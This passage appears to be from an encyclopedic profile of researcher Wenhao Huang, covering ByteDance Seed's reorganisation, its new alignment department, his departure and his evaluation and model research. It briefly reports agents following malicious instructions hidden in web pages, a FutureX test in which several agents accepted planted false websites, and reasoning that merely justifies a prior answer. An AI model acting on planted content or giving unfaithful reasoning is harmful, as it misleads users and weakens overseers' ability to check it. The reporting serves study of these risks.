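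None of the four departments was dedicated to evaluation. According to 钛媒体, their heads included Qin Yujia at Posttrain-Work and Zhu Wenjia at Posttrain-Chat. Qin, whose hiring became public in the same week as Huang's, now ran one of Seed's main departments while Huang did not, although Huang may still have reported directly to Wu.

### The Model-Alignment & Preparedness department

Seed added a fifth department in October. On the 13th, the Shanghai news outlet The Paper reported an internal email announcing "Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness", led by Yan Lin and reporting to Wu. 杨's *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门* (2026) gives the fullest account of the email. Yicai's separately bylined *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026) gives the same leader and reporting line. Yan was previously in charge of calibrating the Doubao models, according to 钛媒体.

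"Alignment" here means keeping a model's behaviour in line with what people intend and with safety limits, and "preparedness" means getting ready for risks that may appear as models become more capable. The department has five main tasks:

- writing specifications for how models should behave
- building a system of safety evaluations
- training models to follow the specifications
- building protective systems
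- monitoring risks.

It is also supposed to work publicly with outside researchers and independent evaluators. Two risks get particular attention: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the behaviour of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. An agent with access to someone's files can do damage if it misunderstands a request or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, whereas a chatbot without tools can only give a bad answer.

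杨 reports that Seed is the first leading Chinese AI lab to have a separate department for this work, which other labs mostly leave to company-wide compliance teams. But in *字节Seed单设安全部门* (2026), 郑嘉意 points out that ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department takes part in release reviews, or can demand more tests or suspend a feature. For comparison, 郑 cites Anthropic's policy of requiring stronger safeguards once a model reaches set levels of capability. ByteDance has published no equivalent rule for the new department.

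Regulation may have contributed to the decision. In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidance saying that agents must not exceed the authority their users give them and calling for third-party testing. 郑 sees an overlap between the guidance and the department's duties but doesn't think regulation alone explains the decision.

### The departure

On 19 October, six days after the news of the department, the social-media account 申妈的朋友圈 reported on 凤凰网 that Huang had recently left. It cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter and didn't give the date of his last day. 杨's version followed 34 minutes later. On 2 November, 凤凰网 credited the news to STAR Market Daily (科创板日报), which may or may not have had its own sources.

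Huang probably did leave, despite this thin sourcing. People close to ByteDance had corrected the story about Gu in June, and on 26 October one of them denied that another Seed leader, Zhou Chang, had left. But no denial about Huang has turned up, nor has any comment from him or official statement from ByteDance.

The November item links Huang's exit to the new department. Its editor thought that Seed was splitting evaluation into functions spread across several stages of engineering, and that Huang's move from training models to evaluating them looked awkward once that was under way. The timing fits this reading, and the department's duties include safety evaluation and work with outside evaluators. The August changes had also moved some testing to a department outside Seed.

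However, the editor quotes nobody to support the connection. The staff who moved to Yan came from the Responsible AI team and part of the Chat team, and none of the accounts of the email mentions Huang's team. Safety evaluation tests whether a model can cause harm, whereas most of what an evaluation team does to guide training tests how well the model performs. Seed already had a Responsible AI team, so Huang may never have been responsible for safety tests. He may also have resigned before 13 October, since "recently" could cover several weeks. It is possible that he lost responsibilities, but the evidence is almost entirely the timing.

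钛媒体 offers a different explanation, that evaluation and management no longer satisfied him after he had led the training of a model from scratch. This is plausible given his career but, like the first explanation, unsourced. Both could be true, and he may also simply have wanted to start a company while investors were eager to fund people from large labs.

### Other exits and the reported start-up

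Huang was one of many senior people to leave Seed. Seven core researchers left in 2025 by mid-November, according to gmt8press' *ByteSeed has seen another core member leave* (2025). One was Qiao Siyuan of the language-model team, who went to Meta. TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025) reports that Qiao had joined ByteDance only that year, following Wu from Google. Two others, Jiang Lu and Tian Zhi, had worked on vision models, and Jiang went to Apple. It is hard to say whether seven departures was unusual without knowing how many core researchers Seed employed. No comparable count for 2026 has turned up.

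Several of the later departures involved start-ups. Five days after the denial about Zhou, the outlet Z Finance reported that he had left to found a company in "physical AI" (AI that acts in the physical world, such as robots). 凤凰网's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026) relays the report, including that a leading US-dollar fund was backing him. Zhou had managed work on video, images and robotics, but in the second half of 2026 a younger colleague, Zeng Yan, had taken over more of his responsibilities. ByteDance had not commented further when the item appeared.

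In its November item on Huang, 凤凰网 reports that some former Seed staff have founded companies and raised money, even though ByteDance has tried to keep people by increasing the value of their stock options. Huang is reportedly planning a start-up too, but this is less well supported than the news that he left. The first report attributes the plan only to "some information" and says that his field and funding are unknown. Nothing more specific had emerged two weeks later, and no company of his had come to light by early December 2026.

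## Research on evaluation and reasoning at ByteDance

dblp lists 40 preprints from 2025 by Huang, who was then at Seed. Judging by their titles, just over half present tests or other ways of evaluating models, which fits his post as head of evaluation. NL2Repo-Bench, for example, tests whether coding agents can write a whole software project from a description. His other work includes Seed-Prover, a system that proves mathematical theorems. Seed1.5-Thinking, listed on csauthors.net's *Wenhao Huang* page, is a reasoning model that ByteDance trained with reinforcement learning.

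### Authorship and credit

Forty studies in a year are too many for one person to carry out, and the author lists suggest that Huang mostly supervised. He is among the last three names on 30 of the 40 preprints. As with the COIG dataset, a place near the end usually marks a senior colleague. That person may have proposed the question and guided the work every week, or may mainly have provided staff and computing time, and the author list doesn't show which. Seed-Prover lists its authors alphabetically by surname, so Huang's fourth place there doesn't indicate his role.

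*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on forecasting, lists Huang as an adviser and one of two contacts for readers. Its project leads were Zhiyuan Zeng, an intern from Fudan University, and Jiashuo Liu. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Ouro models, lists Huang under "Supervision" and credits Rui-Jie Zhu with proposing the project.

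The same colleagues recur across the papers. Ge Zhang, who co-led Ouro, is on 36 of the 40 preprints. Liu worked on FutureX and on the two papers about ranking and calibration discussed below. Huang therefore seems to have overseen a fairly stable group, but it is rarely clear which ideas were his. For the same reason, the safety tests in some of these papers aren't evidence of what he thinks about AI risk or regulation.

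### FutureX: forecasting as a test

Asking about events that happened after a model's training text was collected keeps the answers out of that text. But an agent with web access may still find pages written after the event, and even when it searches for older pages, the results are skewed toward whatever later turned out to matter.

FutureX instead uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so when the agents reply, the answers can't be in their training text or on the web. Developers could still train an agent on similar questions, since many FutureX questions come from fixed templates. The team tries to make this less useful by changing the details every day and by adding and removing source websites.

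An AI agent first collected 2,008 websites. Language models cut these to 636, and human reviewers chose 195 of those. Some are prediction markets, where people bet on events. The team copies questions from these markets, adds wrong options, and removes harmful questions, subjective ones and most yes-or-no ones. This filtering reduced 487 market questions to 36 in one week of July 2025. For other sites, such as car rankings and stock exchanges, the team uses templates with blanks for details like the date or the stock. These templates produce about 500 questions a week.

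Agents have up to 30 minutes per question and forecast at most about a week ahead. When the date arrives, a program visits the source website and Seed1.5-Thinking extracts the outcome. The scoring depends on the type of question:

- A question with one right option earns 1 or 0.
- A ranking earns 1 if every place is right. Otherwise it earns 0.8 times the share of items that belong on the list.
- A number earns max(0, 1 − ((Y − Ŷ)/σ)²), where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the forecast and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity over the past seven days.

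For example, if an index has a standard deviation of 2 points and ends at 100, a forecast of 101 scores 0.75 and a forecast of 102 scores 0. The scoring allows for how unpredictable each quantity is.

*FutureX* gives two different rules for scoring questions with several right options, so it is less clear how the team scores them. If A and B are right and an agent picks A, B and C, it earns 0.8 under the F1 score, which balances missed options against wrong ones. Under the other rule, one wrong option reduces the score to zero.

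Questions with few options count for 10% of the overall score, questions with many options for 20%, open questions about slow-changing quantities for 30%, and open questions about fast-changing ones for 40%.

The team tested 25 models and agents on events from 20 July to 3 August 2025. Grok-4 came first, ahead of Gemini Deep Research, OpenAI's o4-mini with search, and Doubao. Even models without web access did well on the two easier levels, where ByteDance's Doubao-Seed1.6-Thinking beat several agents that could search. Seed1.5-Thinking wrote the extra wrong options for the market questions, and this may have made those options easier for a related model to spot. On the two harder levels, no model earned much more than a fifth of the available points in any subject.

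Forty professionals from accounting firms, consultancies and investment banks also answered 300 questions. They beat the models on every level except questions with many options. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different sets of questions. In a separate test on company results for the second quarter of 2025, the best models came closer to the actual figures than Wall Street analysts' consensus did in about a third of cases.

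FutureX partly measures how well agents search. The researchers took 30 of the easier questions and asked agents for the outcomes a week after the events, when the answers were available online. Grok-4 did best. With most of the language models it ran on, the open-source agent SmolAgent did little better than it had when forecasting, so it was often failing to find the published answers.

The team also tested whether a false website could mislead research agents. It built fake pages supporting unlikely outcomes, such as a Chinese basketball team winning the NBA championship, and put a link to the page in each request. OpenAI's, Doubao's and Qwen's agents accepted the false claim in all five cases, while Gemini's rejected it every time. The test cannot establish how often this happens in ordinary use, because it covered only five cases and each request linked to the fake page. However, searching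 additional sources was not enough to protect three of the four agents.

These models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the benchmark. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted a later version, Zeng, Liu and colleagues' *FutureX* (2026), which again lists Huang as last author. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) evaluates newer agents with the official scorer for the third week of March 2026. *ForecastGym* (2026), which links to FutureX's online question set, tests models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra on a batch of questions that opened on 14 September.

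The 2025 and 2026 scores aren't directly comparable because the questions change every week, so a higher score could mean better agents or easier questions. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) identifies delay as another drawback, since developers must wait days or weeks for outcomes before they know whether a change helped. The FutureX team sees an advantage in the delay because developers can't keep adjusting an agent to the latest scores.

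### Ranking models across several benchmarks

"LLM Swiss Round" is a December 2025 paper about combining results from many benchmarks to decide which model is best overall, using a Swiss-system tournament, a format best known from chess. Liu is the first author and Huang is second to last.

The usual method is to average the scores, but a benchmark on which models differ widely then has more influence than one on which they score alike. These invented scores show the problem:

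| Model | Knowledge | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 62 | 40 | 62.0 |
| B | 82 | 60 | 71 | 71.0 |
| C | 78 | 58 | 35 | 57.0 |
| D | 75 | 50 | 30 | 51.7 |

A beats B on two benchmarks out of three, but B has the higher average because of its 31-point lead in mathematics.

In a Swiss tournament, each player meets opponents with a similar record and never meets the same one twice. Suppose four players, A to D, compete on one benchmark per round, and the higher score wins. In the knowledge round, A beats C and B beats D. In the coding round, A beats B in the winners' match and C beats D in the losers' match. In the mathematics round, A beats D, its only remaining opponent, and B beats C. A finishes with three wins, B with two, C with one and D with none.

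However, if the mathematics round comes second, A and B meet there and B wins the tournament. Simulating many tournaments with different orders and pairings would reduce this effect. A tournament also counts every win equally, so A's two-point lead in coding counts as much as B's 31-point lead in mathematics, even though a two-point lead can easily be due to chance. Neither method can determine how much mathematics should matter to a particular user.

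Swiss tournaments are popular elsewhere in AI evaluation because they save work. *DR-Arena* (2026) gives the minimum number of rounds for n models as log₂ n, rounded up, which is three for six models. *HumorRank* (2026), a comparison of how well models write jokes, needed 12 pairings per prompt for nine models instead of the 36 required to pair every model with every other. Agreement between two AI judges' rankings fell only from 0.889 to 0.861, on a scale where 1 means an identical order, though it fell to 0.806 with eight pairings. This saving hardly matters when the benchmark scores already exist, since comparing two numbers takes almost no work, so a tournament is worth using there only if it produces a better ranking.

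### Rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty

Both methods above give no points for a confident wrong answer or for an honest "I don't know". Reinforcement learning often does the same during training. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model with a 5% chance of being right still does better by guessing.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward that trains a model to state how likely its answer is to be right, and to decline to answer when that probability is below a threshold the user sets. The stated probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers given a 70% chance of being right are correct. Huang is the last of six authors.

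A simple reward shows how declining can pay. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is the user's threshold. If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected reward for answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. With a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer costs 4 points. A model that is 60% likely to be right expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 from answering, so it should decline. At 90% it expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, so it should answer.

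The model also needs a reason to report its probability honestly. One standard method is to subtract a penalty of (outcome − p)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. A model that is right 60% of the time expects a penalty of 0.24 if it says 60% and 0.40 if it claims to be certain.

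Calibration doesn't make a model more knowledgeable. A model that is right on 30% of questions and assigns 30% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer almost every question. A fair test of any such method therefore has to report how many questions the model answered as well as how many it got wrong.

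Wu and colleagues describe the aim as training "honest communicators" rather than good test-takers. Other researchers have pursued similar ideas. *TruthRL*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a reward that penalises false answers and accepts "I don't know" when the model is uncertain. This reward reduced wrong answers on several question-answering benchmarks.

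### Ouro: using the same layers several times

Ouro passes each token through the same layers up to four times, feeding the output of the last layer back into the first. A language model normally uses each layer once per token, so developers add layers to do more computation, and the extra parameters take up memory. The smaller Ouro model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, so four passes give it the depth of a 96-layer network.

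Zhu and colleagues trained the models on 7.7 trillion tokens from public datasets. They began with eight loops but reduced them to four when training became unstable. For the larger model, with 2.6 billion parameters, they doubled the number of layers by copying them, much as Huang's team at 01.AI had done with part of Yi-6B. In the acknowledgements, Zhu and colleagues thank Zhu Wenjia, who ran Seed when Huang joined, for words that "opened our eyes to what the real problems are in current models".

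These are some of the scores, in per cent, from before the final fine-tuning for reasoning. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and the Qwen3 models are ordinary models from Alibaba.

| Model | MMLU | BBH | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 67.4 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.2 | 71.0 | 59.6 | 77.4 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 74.6 | 80.5 | 90.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.6 | 77.7 | 62.3 | 84.8 |

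Ouro matched or beat models about three times its size on reasoning puzzles and mathematics, but not on general knowledge or code. Its smaller size saves memory but not computation, because four loops through 1.4 billion parameters take more computation per token than one pass through 4 billion. Some of its lead in mathematics may also come from the last stage of training, which included many worked problems. After fine-tuning for reasoning, the larger Ouro model scored 50.3% on the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, compared with 66.7% for Qwen3 8B.

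Small controlled experiments give better evidence that looping itself helps. In one, networks had to evaluate long arithmetic expressions without writing down intermediate steps. On the hardest set, a three-layer network got 11.0% right, and the same design looped four times got 92.2%. A network with 12 different layers, which does as much computation as the looped one, got 34.8%. In another experiment, networks that memorised invented biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without looping. Looping therefore seems to help a model combine facts but not store more of them, which is consistent with Ouro's weaker MMLU results.

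The smaller model's MMLU score rose from 41.2% with one loop to 60.4% with two and 67.5% with four, then fell to 64.5% with eight, which was more loops than it had used in most of its training.

#### Deciding when to stop

Easy tokens shouldn't need all four loops, so Ouro has a small "gate" that estimates after each loop t the probability λ_t of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop n is

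1 − (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2)…(1 − λ_n),

and the model stops when this passes a chosen limit. For example, if λ_1 is 0.2 and λ_2 is 0.5, the total after two loops is 0.6, so a limit of 0.5 stops the model there.

During pretraining the gate tends to favour the last loop, which then receives more training, so the gate favours it even more. Zhu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probabilities over all the loops. They then freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only when another loop noticeably improves the prediction. With an average of 2.5 loops, the model reached about 66% on MMLU, close to its score with all four.

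*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) casts some doubt on how well the first stage teaches the gate to recognise easy tokens. Small models trained this way mostly stopped at the third or fourth loop, and most tokens stopped at the same loop as the previous token. The proposed explanation is that the reward pushes each token separately towards a spread of loops, whether the token is easy or hard. The suggested remedy is to require the spread only on average across tokens. The models had only 160 million parameters, so the result may not fully apply to Ouro.

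#### Safety and faithfulness tests

Zhu and colleagues gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4o rate the replies. Replies became safer with more loops, even beyond four loops, where benchmark scores fell. After fine-tuning for reasoning, the smaller model received the worst rating on 0.9% of its replies and the larger one on 0.3%, against 0.9% for a comparable Qwen3 model. That is one reply for the larger model and three for each of the others, a difference too small to show that any of them is safer.

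The researchers also looked at whether Ouro's intermediate steps affect its answer. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes produce reasoning that only justifies an answer they have already reached. When a Qwen3 model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, the researchers could predict its final answer almost perfectly before it had written any reasoning. Ouro's answers, however, changed between loops. Only 361 of 1,000 were the same after the second loop as after the fourth.

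Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign of faithful reasoning, and it does show that the later loops affect the answer. But on a yes-or-no question, coin flips would agree about half the time, so 36% agreement suggests that the second loop leans towards one answer and later loops often reverse it. That needn't involve careful reconsideration. The researchers also didn't alter the intermediate steps to see whether the answer changed, which would be a stronger test. Work done inside the loops is also harder for people to check than written reasoning, because it consists of long lists of numbers.

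#### Later work on Ouro

Other groups have since built on the Ouro models. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) evaluates both models on tasks that require combining software tools. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies a version of the larger model that other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning, using a fixed four loops. Zhu and colleagues had seen no significant gains from reinforcement learning, partly because standard software couldn't handle a varying number of loops.

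*Closing the Loop* (2026) presents OrbitLM, a looped model trained on 1.48 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of Ouro's total. OrbitLM roughly matched the smaller Ouro model on MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME and was better at following instructions, but it did worse on code and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Much of Ouro's mathematical ability therefore seems achievable with far less training text.
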